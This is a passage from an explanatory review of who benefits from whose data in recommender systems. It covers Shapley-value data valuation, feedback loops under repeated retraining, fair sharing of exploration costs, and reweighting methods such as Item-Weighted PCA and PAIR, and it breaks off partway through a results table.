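Nobody in the added sample is in the fixed set, so the value excludes any benefit that people get from their own data. In the previous section's terms, the procedure measures a group's outflow to a typical set of users, using recall instead of training loss.

Liu, Weis and colleagues used LightGCN with Gowalla check-ins, Yelp business reviews and Amazon book reviews. Power-niche users make up 23–26% of users and supply 38–45% of interactions. Their data raised overall recall more than any other group's in all three datasets. These data also raised niche users' recall by up to 10%. They were the most valuable to niche users on Gowalla and Yelp, and the second most valuable on Amazon. Light-mainstream users' data were often the least valuable.

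On Yelp, adding users from any group hardly changed overall recall, perhaps because tastes in businesses are more idiosyncratic. The main results also depend on one fixed set of users per dataset. When Liu, Weis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fixed sets, increasing the size of each by 30%, adding power-niche users still gave the best results.

They conclude that power-niche data help both niche and mainstream users, although they had expected niche users' data to help niche users at the expense of mainstream ones. The evidence that mainstream users benefit is indirect, because they report recall for everyone and for niche users but not for mainstream users alone. About half of the fixed users are niche, so if niche recall rose by 0.010 and overall recall by 0.005, mainstream users would have gained nothing.

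The procedure also starts from a fifth of the users, whereas a platform already has everyone's data. The first few thousand niche users may supply patterns that the next few thousand only repeat. To find out what a platform would lose if a group left, an auditor should instead delete that group's data from the full dataset and retrain the model.

### Separating taste from volume

The samples contain equal numbers of users, not equal amounts of data. Dividing each group's share of interactions by its share of users gives the interactions per user, relative to the average for the dataset:

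| | Gowalla | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-mainstream | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Light-niche | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Power-mainstream | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Power-niche | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.69 |

On Gowalla, a power-niche user supplies about four times as many interactions as a light-mainstream user, so volume alone could explain the gap in value between these two groups. It could also explain the gap between power-niche and light-niche users, whose interaction counts differ by a factor of three to four.

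Comparing users with similar activity levels comes much closer to isolating the effect of taste. In all three datasets, light-niche and light-mainstream users supply almost the same amount of data. Power-niche users supply more than power-mainstream users, by 12% on Gowalla, 3% on Yelp and 19% on Amazon. Power-niche users' data also raised overall recall more in all three datasets, which is the best evidence that taste itself matters. But the two power groups' data amounts are closest on Yelp, where the gains were tiny, and on Amazon some of the lead may come from the extra 19%.

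Data from users with niche tastes may be more useful partly because it covers more obscure items. A model trained on a fifth of the users has few or no interactions for many of these items, so it can't match them to anyone. Niche users supply the missing interactions, while mainstream users mostly add data on hits that the model already covers.

A stricter test would match the samples by number of interactions. On Gowalla, 100 power-niche users supply about as many interactions as 420 light-niche users. *Market-Aware Models for Efficient Cross-Market Recommendation* (2023) does something similar with countries, randomly reducing each source market's data to the size of the target market's before comparing sources. With individual users, the auditor must either sample fewer power users or delete part of each one's history. Sampling fewer users preserves the long histories, which may be valuable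 because they link many items, while shortening the histories tests whether power users' interactions are individually worth more.

The appropriate comparison depends on the decision. A platform choosing which users to recruit needs the value per user, while one choosing which records to keep needs the value per interaction.

### The Shapley value

The value of adding a group depends on whose data the model already has. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every order in which the participants could arrive. Suppose that Ana and Ben have identical tastes and Dev has different ones. A model trained on Ana's data alone makes 6 useful recommendations to a fixed set of other users, and so does one trained on Ben's alone. Ana and Ben together still produce 6. Dev's data alone produce 3, but combining them with Ana's, Ben's or both produces 12. The table shows what each person adds:

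| Order of arrival | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Dev | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ana, Dev, Ben | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben, Ana, Dev | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben, Dev, Ana | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev, Ana, Ben | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Dev, Ben, Ana | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The values add up to the full 12. Leave-one-out would give Ana and Ben nothing, because each can replace the other, and would give Dev 6. For n participants, if V(S) is the score of a model trained on the data of group S, the Shapley value of participant i is:

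φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

The sum covers all n! orders, and S contains everyone who arrives before i.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, apply this to training data. They show that three conditions determine the formula, up to a constant that sets the scale:

- A participant who never changes the score gets zero.
- Two participants who always change the score by the same amount get the same value.
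- If a score is the sum of separate scores, a participant's value is the sum of the values for each.

The third condition lets an auditor calculate what a group's data are worth to niche users and to mainstream users separately, then add the results.

The main obstacle is computation, because exact values require a model for every possible combination of participants. That is about a million models for 20 people, and for the 943 users of MovieLens 100K the number has 284 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, add participants one by one and record each change in the score. They stop once the score is close to that of the full data and count the remaining participants as adding zero. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) justifies this shortcut on the grounds that additions matter less as the training set grows. However, it may undervalue people with rare tastes who come late in an order,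 because their data could greatly help a few users while barely changing the average score.

For four groups, the exact calculation needs only 16 models, counting the one with no added group. Training each model 20 times to average out noise takes 320 runs, about a third as many as retraining once without each MovieLens user.

### Why linked data complicate the calculation

In most uses of Data Shapley, each training example, such as one patient's measurements and diagnosis, is complete in itself. A recommender's interactions link users to items, and users to each other through shared items, so it isn't obvious whether the auditor should value users, items or single interactions. Liu, Weis and colleagues chose users because that is the most useful unit for a platform deciding what new data to collect.

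A harder problem is that people both supply data and receive recommendations. The model needs some of Ana's history to serve her, so a randomly assembled group that leaves her out can't benefit her. If the score counts useful recommendations to everyone in the group, adding Ana raises it partly because she gets recommendations too. Her value then combines her data's benefit to others with its benefit to her. Keeping the same set of recipients in every model avoids this.

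*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (Chi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Shapley value to networks of linked data. In graph neural networks, a family that includes LightGCN, each node's representation also draws on its neighbours, so one node can affect the model by several routes. Chi and colleagues treat each route as a separate participant. They count only orders of arrival in which a node comes after the node through which it contributes, since otherwise it would add nothing, and in which connected participants stay together. Adding up the routes gives a value for the node, but Liu, Weis and colleagues argue that such a total has no clear interpretation for comparing whole populations of users.

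### Earlier and newer valuations of recommender data

In an earlier study, *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy*, Paraschiv and Laoutaris (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about niche users. They found that the most valuable users rated mainly popular films, and that some users were worth up to four times as much as others. To value the 610 MovieLens users in their data, they clustered them by taste and calculated a Shapley value for each cluster. They scored a model by its "clicks", meaning predictions with an error below a chosen threshold.

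Much of this may come from the method. To get from clusters to individuals, Paraschiv and Laoutaris gave each user the following value, then rescaled the results to match the total number of clicks:

user's value = Σ [cluster's value / (1 + user's distance from its centre)]

Paraschiv and Laoutaris's method scores a user near the centre of a cluster higher than one with unusual tastes, even if nobody has tested what the second user's data do for others. It also counts clicks on recommendations made to the people who supplied the data. In their illustration, one user's data produce 12 clicks, another's produce 15 and both together produce 28. The Shapley values are 12.5 and 15.5, but only one of the 28 clicks comes from pooling the data. They acknowledge that the method favours people who agree with the existing popularity ranking over those who contribute something new.

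Newer methods mostly estimate the value of interactions in order to train better models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems*, point out that matrix factorization and LightGCN need retraining whenever an interaction is removed. They instead use an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a user's history from an incomplete version, and train a second network to estimate Shapley values in a single pass. They also found that interactions that look like noise can be useful, since removing ratings below 3 stars lowered recall@10 by 5% for CDs and 6% for games.

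This approach is fast because it hides interactions from an already trained model, so it measures how an interaction helps predict the same user's behaviour, but not what the model learned from it about items that other people might like. *Beyond Models! Explainable Data Valuation and Metric Adaption for Recommendation* (2025) instead trains a separate component to score data by how much they contribute to the recommender's performance on whichever accuracy measure the developer chooses. *A Plug-and-play Model-agnostic Embedding Enhancement Approach for Explainable Recommendation* (2025) values sets of interactions together to capture relationships among items. A single score for each interaction or set still doesn't show who benefits from it.

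### A table of givers and receivers

To find out who benefits, an auditor can score each retrained model separately for every group of recipients. The invented figures below are for a music service where 80% of listeners are pop fans, 10% jazz fans and 10% metal fans. The auditor takes a fixed set of listeners from all three groups, adds 10,000 interactions from other members of one group, retrains, and records the change in recall in percentage points:

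| Data added from | Pop fans | Jazz fans | Metal fans | All listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop fans | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +1.61 |
| Jazz fans | +0.6 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +0.80 |
| Metal fans | +0.1 | +0.3 | +2.5 | +0.36 |

Each row shows how adding one group's data affects recommendations for every group, and each column shows how one group is affected by each group's data. One retrained model provides the results for a row, so each repetition requires four models, including the one with no added data. The last column is the average of the others, weighted by the number of listeners in each group. By that average, pop fans' data are the most valuable, although they make recommendations worse for metal fans.

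Comparing samples of equal size isolates the effect of taste, but it doesn't establish whether the exchange between two groups is reciprocal, because groups supply different amounts of data. Suppose there are eight pop fans for every jazz fan, each group supplies data in proportion to its numbers, and effects grow in proportion to the data. Multiplying the data supplied by the number of recipients and the effect on each gives 1 × 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 for the benefit from jazz fans to pop fans, and 8 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.0 for the benefit in return, which is fairly balanced. Real effects usually diminish as data accumulate, so the auditor should check this estimate by deleting each group's data from the full training set and measuring the effect on the other group. The recipients' own histories must stay in, or the model can't serve them.

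Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, provide part of such a table for real users. They trained recommenders once on children's data alone and once on everybody's, then scored the top 50 recommendations to children by NDCG. RP3β recommends items that are linked to a user's history through other users, and iALS is a form of matrix factorization:

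| Method | Films, children's data → all data | Music, children's data → all data | Books, children's data → all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity list | 0.152 → 0.129 | 0.013 → 0.011 | 0.025 → 0.020 |
| RP3β | 0.222 → 0.287 | 0.039 → 0.043 | 0.028 → 0.103 |
| iALS | 0.197 → 0.292 | 0.033 → 0.038 | 0.034 → 0.106 |

Older users' data improved recommendations for children when the method was personalized. When the method was a single popularity list, the data lowered the scores of children's recommendations, though not significantly for books. A popularity list trained on everyone mostly shows children what adults like, while a personalized method can give more weight to adults whose tastes resemble a child's.

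The gains don't measure the effect of taste alone, because children supply only about 3% of the interactions in the original film and book data. The children's data also include only 2,196 of the 16,477 books, so part of the large gain for books may come from having any data at all about the other 14,281.

### What a negative entry means

A negative entry means that a particular model performed worse for the receiving group after the giving group's data were added. It doesn't mean that the data are inaccurate or that the giving group is at fault. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. They suggest that its patients differed from the general population. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham it didn't distinguish people who developed the disease from those who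 did not.

Whether another group's data helps can depend on the model. *Cross-Market Product Recommendation* (2021) added American data to recommenders for shoppers on Amazon's sites in other countries. For Mexico, NDCG@10 fell from 0.563 to 0.516 with one form of matrix factorization, but rose from 0.521 to 0.551 with a version that also used a neural network. The effect can also depend on which country supplies the data. With the second model, American data raised India's score from 0.597 to 0.602, but the average over all the source countries was 0.581, so data from at least one other country must have lowered India's score.

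Data from another group are more likely to harm recommendations when the groups have little in common or the receiving group already has plenty of data. *Aiming at the Target* (2024) gives both explanations for its finding that adding data from a different type of product sometimes reduced accuracy. But similar tastes don't guarantee a better result. In *Data Optimisation for a Deep Learning Recommender System* (2021), data from a market with similar buying habits were more useful than data from a dissimilar one in two of three tests, and slightly less useful in the third.

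Before treating an entry as real harm, the auditor should repeat the experiment with new samples and new fixed sets. In a four-by-four table, roughly one of the 16 entries would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if no group affected any other. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) argues that the choice of test data can also systematically distort Shapley values. On the invented music service, for example, pop fans' data would look harmful if the test set contained only metal fans, but would look the most valuable if it were a random sample of all listeners.

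## Tracking benefits as the system retrains on its own results

The tests in the previous sections treat the training data as given, but on a working platform the recommender influences the data it is later trained on. Chen and colleagues divide this feedback loop into three stages: people's behaviour supplies the data, the platform trains a model on it, and the model's recommendations influence people's behaviour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) points out that even small distortions can compound, because each round starts from the results of the last. Who benefits from whose data can therefore change even if everyone's tastes stay the same.

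### How a one-click lead grows

Suppose that two films appeal equally to everyone, but film A has 11 clicks and film B has 10. In each round, 100 new people see one film each, and half of them click on it. The table shows the average number of clicks for A and B under three rules:

| Rule | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the leader | 11 to 10 | 61 to 10 | 111 to 10 |
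| Show each film to half of the people | 11 to 10 | 36 to 35 | 61 to 60 |
| Show each film in proportion to its clicks | 11 to 10 | 37 to 34 | 63 to 58 |

Under the first rule, A's share of the clicks rises from 52% to 92%. Under the third, it stays at 52% on average, so retraining on clicks doesn't by itself widen the gap. The gap widens because the system shows only A and then counts the resulting clicks as evidence that people prefer A.

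Viewers lose nothing, since they like both films equally, but B's makers lose nearly all their exposure. If 60% of people would have clicked on B, viewers would lose too, with 10 fewer clicks a round. The system would never detect this, because it never shows B.

Dividing clicks by showings corrects part of the error. If each film had 20 showings at the start, A's click rate was 55% and B's 50%. After 200 more showings, A's rate is 111/220, or 50.5%, which correctly suggests that the films are about equally appealing. But a system that always shows the film with the higher rate would still choose A, and it can't learn more about B without showing B to someone.

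An auditor can make this correction only if the platform recorded what it showed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, urge platforms to log people's behaviour together with information about the recommender in use.

The loop can also hide differences between users. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example with two film viewers whose tastes differ. A recommender that learns from responses to its own suggestions comes to treat their tastes as the same. One that recommends films at random doesn't make this mistake.

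### Simulating many rounds

Few researchers outside the platforms can experiment on a live recommender, so most of them study the loop by simulation. The usual procedure is:

1. Invent users with known tastes, or start from real people's ratings.
2. Train a recommender and produce a list for every user.
3. Apply a rule that determines what each user picks from the list.
4. Add the picks to the data, retrain, and repeat.
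5. Run the same simulation with random recommendations, or with ideal ones based on users' true tastes, and compare the results.

Researchers need a comparison with ideal recommendations because people with similar tastes would choose many of the same things anyway. They can make this comparison only with simulated users, since nobody knows real people's true tastes.

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user picked the item with the highest value of:

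known appeal × (position in the list)^−0.8

An item in tenth place therefore had to be 6.3 times as appealing as the top item for a user to prefer it. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it retrained at each of the last 90 steps. (The text also mentions 1,000 steps, but the runs it describes have 100.)

Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how alike users' behaviour became. The index divides the number of items two users both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If Ana and Ben each watched ten films and five were the same, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. The study compared each user with the person whose representation in the recommender was most similar.

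After a single round of training, partners behaved slightly more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one, and users got no matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility relative to ideal recommendations were generally those whose behaviour had become most like their partners'. This suggests that repeated retraining serves people badly when the model is wrong about whom they resemble.

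Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Simulation as Experiment* how much the result depends on the choice of partners. They rebuilt the simulation but paired users by their true tastes, which changed one line of code in hundreds. Matrix factorization then made users less alike than ideal recommendations did, reversing the conclusion. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, since the replication averaged 400 trials and Chaney and colleagues averaged ten. *T-RECS* (2021) also used 400 trials with the same simulation. Winecoff and colleagues consider both ways of pairing reasonable. But a recommender gives similar lists to users it represents similarly, so pairing users by its own representations probably builds in some of the overlap. The finding about users with low utility relies on the same pairing and may be just as sensitive to it.

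### When tastes or profiles change

Chaney and colleagues kept tastes fixed, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let them change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They simulated one user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For about half of the items, a click raised the user's interest and a showing without a click lowered it, by up to 0.01 each time. For the rest, the effects were reversed. The user's initial interest in each item was between −1 and 1, but interest in an item shown and clicked at every step could rise by as much as 50.

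Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender that always knew the user's current interests narrowed them faster than two less accurate ones that had to learn them by trial and error. Even random recommendations changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

Adding a little random noise to the all-knowing recommender made the problem worse, because it helped the system discover items whose appeal grew even faster. More noise slowed the change. The best protection was continual exploration combined with a steady supply of new items, which limited how often any one item could appear.

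Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tested whether the loop affects minorities more. They started from about a million MovieLens ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women, with the women supplying 25% of the ratings. They then simulated 20 rounds with a nearest-neighbour method, a form of matrix factorization called BPR, and a popularity list. Simulated users were more likely to pick items near the top of their lists. All three methods recommended increasingly popular films. This trend was steepest for BPR, which also came to recommend a much narrower range of films.

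Mansoury and colleagues tracked tastes by comparing the mix of genres in each person's history with the mix at the start. Women's histories changed more than men's under all three methods, and they moved toward the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Men's histories moved slightly away from that average. The researchers point out that these are changes in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves. But the system uses that record to choose what women see next, so it may serve them less well even if they still want the same films.

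Lin and colleagues found an excess of action films in women's recommendations, and Mansoury and colleagues' simulation also suggests how that excess could grow. When women pick films from these lists, the picks enter their histories, which then look more like men's. The simulation doesn't show whether the cause is women's smaller share of the ratings or something particular to their tastes. Repeating it with equal numbers of men and women would help separate the two.

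Chong and Abeliuk (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems*, used real ratings of 100 jokes rather than simulated reactions. They trained recommenders on 500 people, then recommended one joke to each of about 4,000 others. One version never retrained, while the other retrained with the new people's ratings after every 100 recommendations. Inequality in how often the system recommended each joke, measured by the Gini coefficient, grew faster with retraining, especially for a method that favoured jokes with high average ratings. If everyone had received the joke they rated highest, the coefficient would have been about 0.4, so some of the inequality reflected real preferences.

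The two versions also differed when someone had never rated the recommended joke. The version without retraining counted the joke anyway, while the retrained version tried that person's next two recommendations. The retrained version may therefore have favoured widely rated jokes for reasons unrelated to retraining.

### A simulation from 2026

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, May 2026) reports a larger test of eight personalized methods and a popularity list on four datasets. In each of 50 rounds, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and gave it a rating of about 4. Almost every method concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time. The main exception was NeuMF, a neural network, which spread its recommendations more widely on the smallest dataset.

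Some growth in the popularity of recommended items was inevitable, because every round added ratings. On the larger of two MovieLens datasets, random recommendations would have given each film about two more ratings per round. The average popularity of the films the methods recommended grew much faster than that.

Recommendations were sometimes concentrated on items other than the biggest hits. The matrix factorization method iALS became the most accurate on the larger MovieLens dataset and on Epinions, a set of product reviews. It recommended few of the biggest hits and hardly any of the least popular items. An auditor who checked only the average popularity of its recommendations would miss the providers it left out.

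The accuracy scores in this simulation are weak evidence of whether users benefited, because a method could score well just by predicting what it had recommended before. Holzleitner and colleagues held out a random fifth of the growing data for testing, including picks that simulated users had made at random from earlier recommendations. On the Amazon music data, 50 rounds added 531,550 picks to 104,546 real interactions, so by the end about five-sixths of the data were simulated.

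Real platforms have a milder form of this problem. Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on data from a live service favour methods similar to the one the service was using. A platform could therefore see accuracy rise from one version to the next without serving anyone better. To check, it could show a small random sample of items to some users and score each version on their responses.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, reports that researchers test most methods for reducing bias on a single round of training. Such a test can't show whether the benefit lasts through repeated retraining.

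### Simulated users and real ones

Critics can reasonably say that these simulations build in their results. Jiang and colleagues assumed that clicking on many items makes people like them more, so interests could be expected to become extreme. In the other two simulations of popularity, users couldn't reject recommendations that didn't suit them. In Mansoury and colleagues' version, someone who hates action films still picks them if they top her list, and Holzleitner and colleagues' users ignored their own tastes entirely when choosing from a list. Mansoury and colleagues also give a short proof that popularity must rise, but it assumes that recommended items are always more popular than the items in the data.

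Winecoff and colleagues defend simplified models when their purpose is to show that a mechanism is possible. They cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which includes little about real housing but shows that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a city. By that standard, the recommender simulations show that a feedback loop can concentrate exposure even if users' tastes stay the same. They don't show how strong this effect is on Netflix or Spotify. Comparisons between methods are more informative than the size of any one effect, because every method in a simulation faces the same users.

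The simulation studies also use the same words for different things. Winecoff and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues measured changes within one person, while Chaney and colleagues compared one person with another. Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar measured both in a 2020 simulation. In it, recommendations kept individuals from narrowing their consumption but made people's consumption more alike. Both can happen if, for example, everyone branches out into the same new films.

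Evidence from real services is mixed too. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and others, which found that the films MovieLens recommended and the films users engaged with both became less diverse over time. They point out that users' interests might have narrowed anyway. They also cite research by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who found that Facebook users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing political views more than the algorithm did. Flaxman, Goel and Rao associated online services with greater political polarization between users, but also with more exposure to the side that people liked less.

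The 60-day Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues is a clearer case of recommendation widening consumption. Updates to the recommender shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, though not to the most niche ones. Most of the simulations would predict the opposite from repeated retraining. But the updates may have included better algorithms as well as newer data, and 60 days may be too short for a slow effect to appear.

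Even a randomized experiment can miss the feedback loop created when a recommender retrains on its own results. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and warned that recommendations can indirectly affect people in the control group through the choices of those who receive them. This can happen through training data. If a platform tests a new recommender on half its users but trains both versions on everybody's clicks, each half influences the other's recommendations. To measure the loop, the platform would need to train each version only on its own users' data and compare the versions after several rounds of retraining.

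### Early users and the cost of exploration

The simplest way to correct a one-click lead is to show film B to some people. Showing an item to learn about it, when another looks better, is called exploration. It raises a question of fairness between early and late users, because early users bear the risk of trying the item while later users get most of the benefit.

Suppose that 50% of people would click on a familiar film. A new film has a 25% chance of being one that 60% would click on; otherwise, 40% would. If the platform shows the new film to 200 people instead of the familiar one, they lose 10 clicks in total, on average. If this trial reveals which film is better, the next 10,000 people gain 250 clicks in total, on average. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes the first group's loss as one that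 future users impose on current ones.

People who stay with a service may make up for what they lose by exploring when they benefit from later trials, but those who leave soon after joining do not. Someone who arrives late can also do very well without exploring. According to *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018), a person who can see the results of others' trials can, under certain conditions, keep their total loss below a fixed amount however long they continue.

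Early users get influence in return. In the example of the two equally liked films, the first 21 clicks determined what the next 200 people saw. Late users benefit from what the system has learned but also inherit its mistakes. Providers face the reverse problem, because a film that arrives after its rivals have built up clicks may never get a trial.

### How one group's data can misdirect exploration

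Raghavan and colleagues show that exploration can also burden one group because another group is present. In their example, travellers reach the same destination by one of two bridges, and nobody knows which is faster. The majority, 95% of travellers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and the other 5% can use either. Only about 250 of 100,000 travellers therefore have a choice.

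The system uses a common method that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option. The bonus shrinks as the system gathers data, so that it tries options it knows less about:

score = average result so far + c / √(number of trials)

With the smallest c that the proof allows, about 6.8, the bonus is 0.02 after 95,000 trips over the top bridge and 0.10 after 4,750 over the bottom one. The true difference between the bridges is only 0.003, so the system sends nearly all of the 250 travellers over the bottom bridge. Without the majority's data, the top bridge would be the unfamiliar one and the system would send them there. The majority's data therefore harm them if the top bridge is better and help them if the bottom one is.

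No algorithm can guarantee the better of the two outcomes, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart in time. The harm is also small. If all 250 take the wrong bridge, they lose about 0.8 in total, on a scale where the best possible trip is worth 1.

In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) call the example somewhat pathological because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of travellers grows. They show that if the difference stays fixed and the system runs long enough, one group's presence no longer makes another worse off. This result may not help much on a platform where new items keep arriving and the system never stops learning.

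Raghavan and colleagues also show that deliberate exploration is unnecessary under some conditions. If people's options vary enough at random, a system that always picks what looks best still collects the data it needs, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. The two-film example lacks this variation because everyone chooses from the same two films and the same one always looks better. Whether a real catalogue varies enough probably depends on the item, and it seems least likely for an obscure item that the system never ranks first for anyone.

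### Sharing the cost of exploration

When several groups could try an unknown item, the cheapest approach is to use the group that loses least from each trial. Baek and Farias prove that this can leave that group with no benefit at all from sharing data. The following figures simplify their example. An unfamiliar song turns out to be worse than what two groups of listeners already have, but the system has to test it to find out:

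| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per trial | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Trials needed if the group is alone | 8 | 4 |
| Total loss if the group is alone | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Group A needs more trials because its usual music is closer in quality to the new song, which makes the difference harder to detect. If the groups share data, eight trials are enough for both. Giving all eight to A minimizes the total loss, at 4.0. A is then no better off than it would be alone, while B's loss falls by 2.8.

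Baek and Farias instead apply the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. It maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains, which is equivalent to maximizing their product. Here the rule gives six trials to A and two to B. A saves 1.0, B saves 1.4, and the total loss rises from 4.0 to 4.4.

To test the rule, they used medical records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between people. They fitted a model to the records and calculated how much each of three racial groups would gain from shared learning about doses:

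| Gain from sharing | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Nash bargaining | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

The group that gained least under the first approach more than tripled its gain, while the total gain fell by only 0.8%. Group B's gain fell by more than a quarter, though it still benefited most. Sharing can reduce the total by much more than this. In randomly generated problems with 50 groups, the median loss was 1.5% of the total gain, but in problems with a deliberately lopsided structure it was 52%.

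A recommender could apply the same idea by rotating unfamiliar items among groups of users instead of always testing them on the people who lose least. That would be harder than in the warfarin calculation, because the platform would have to estimate each group's loss from a bad recommendation and how well that group would have done alone.

The method is also less suited to sharing the burden of trials between early and late users. Baek and Farias assume that users from every group keep arriving, so the system can move trials from one group to another. Late users can't take over trials that were necessary before they joined. A platform can still spread new trials across old and new accounts. An auditor can check whether it does by grouping users by joining date and comparing how many exploratory recommendations each group received and how often those recommendations failed.

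## Rebalancing recommendations between users and between items

A platform can correct an imbalance by giving some data more weight when the model trains, or by re-ranking, which changes the order of recommendations after the model has scored them. Weighting changes what the model learns, so it may improve recommendations for several groups at once, but it doesn't guarantee any provider a place in anyone's list. Re-ranking can guarantee places, but it relies on the model's scores, even for items with little training data.

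### Giving less popular items more weight

Ordinary PCA neglects niche items because it spends its limited number of components where they reduce the total error most. Item-Weighted PCA, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, changes that goal. Write xⱼ for the column of data about item j and x̂ⱼ for the model's reconstruction of it. With a fixed number of components, the method maximizes:

Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ · x̂ⱼ), where wⱼ = 1/‖xⱼ‖

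When the data consist of likes, ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the number of people who like the item. An item with 100 likes has a weight of 1/10, and one with 4 likes has a weight of 1/2. If every weight were 1, the method would be ordinary PCA.

Suppose that three users like songs A, B and C, and two others like songs D, E, F and G. A model with one component can keep only one group's tastes, and it keeps the group with the higher score:

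| | Majority (9 likes) | Minority (8 likes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 9 | 8 |
| Item-Weighted PCA | 9/√3 = 5.2 | 8/√2 = 5.7 |

With the weights, the recommendations reflect the minority's tastes but none of the majority's. If the minority liked only D and E, as in the earlier example of five songs, its weighted score would be 2.8, still below the majority's.

With more components, popular and less popular items can share them. Liu and colleagues construct an idealized case in which ordinary PCA gives every component to popular items and Item-Weighted PCA gives popular items half. A cruder remedy, which divides each column by its length before running PCA, gives popular items none.

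Results on real data also suggest that giving niche items too much weight does harm. The cruder remedy did more than Item-Weighted PCA to stop components from specializing in single popular items, but its recommendations were less accurate. With 32 components, Item-Weighted PCA raised recall@20 over ordinary PCA by 51.7% on Last.fm and 16% on MovieLens. Ordinary PCA is a weak baseline, however, and Item-Weighted PCA performed only about as well as more advanced recommenders.

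The method is also slow. Liu and colleagues chose a goal for which a computer can find the exact optimum, but their upper bound on the running time grows with the number of items to the power of 5.5, so doubling the catalogue could multiply the time by about 45. They tested the method on 1,529 artists and 1,200 films, far fewer items than a large shop sells.

### Weighting active users as well

PAIR (Popularity-and-Activity-Informed Reweighting) weights users as well as items. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* introduces it after finding that data from active users with niche tastes raised recall most. PAIR modifies Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), a way of training on pairs of items. For a user u, training takes an item i that u interacted with and an item j that u did not, and adjusts the model to score i above j. PAIR minimizes:

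−Σᵤ dᵤ^α · average of [dᵢ^(−β) · ln σ(ŷᵤᵢ − ŷᵤⱼ)]

Here ŷ is the model's score, σ converts the difference between two scores into a number from 0 to 1, and dᵤ and dᵢ are the numbers of interactions that user u and item i have. The average covers randomly drawn pairs of items.

The developer chooses α and β. With α = 0, all users have the same influence on training, apart from the item weights. With α = 1, their influence is proportional to their number of interactions. A higher β gives more weight to interactions with rare items. If both are 0.5, a user with 400 interactions has twice the influence of one with 100, and each interaction with an item that has 100 interactions gets ten times the weight of one with an item that has 10,000. So an active user of the rarer items has 20 times the influence of a light user of the popular ones.

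The item weight is a form of inverse propensity weighting, which corrects for differences in exposure. If Ana had a 10% chance of coming across a film she likes, her click stands for about ten people with the same taste, nine of whom never saw the film, so training counts her click ten times. Researchers often don't know these chances, called propensities, so they assume these grow with the square root of an item's popularity. But some items are popular because people like them, not because the platform showed them more, and this assumption gives their clicks too little weight.

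Using popularity-based item weights alone is the same as PAIR with α = 0, so a comparison of the two shows what the activity weight adds. The table gives recall@20 for matrix factorization (MF) and LightGCN:

| | No weights (α = β = 0) | Activity only (α = 1) | Items only | PAIR | PAIR's α, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF, Gowalla | 0.0976 | 0.0910 | 0.1203 | 0.1203 | 0, 0.5 |
| MF, Yelp | 0.0276 | 0.0277 | 0.0350 | 0.0344 | 0.5, 0.5 |
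| MF, Amazon | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.0040 | 0.0043 | 0.75, 0 |
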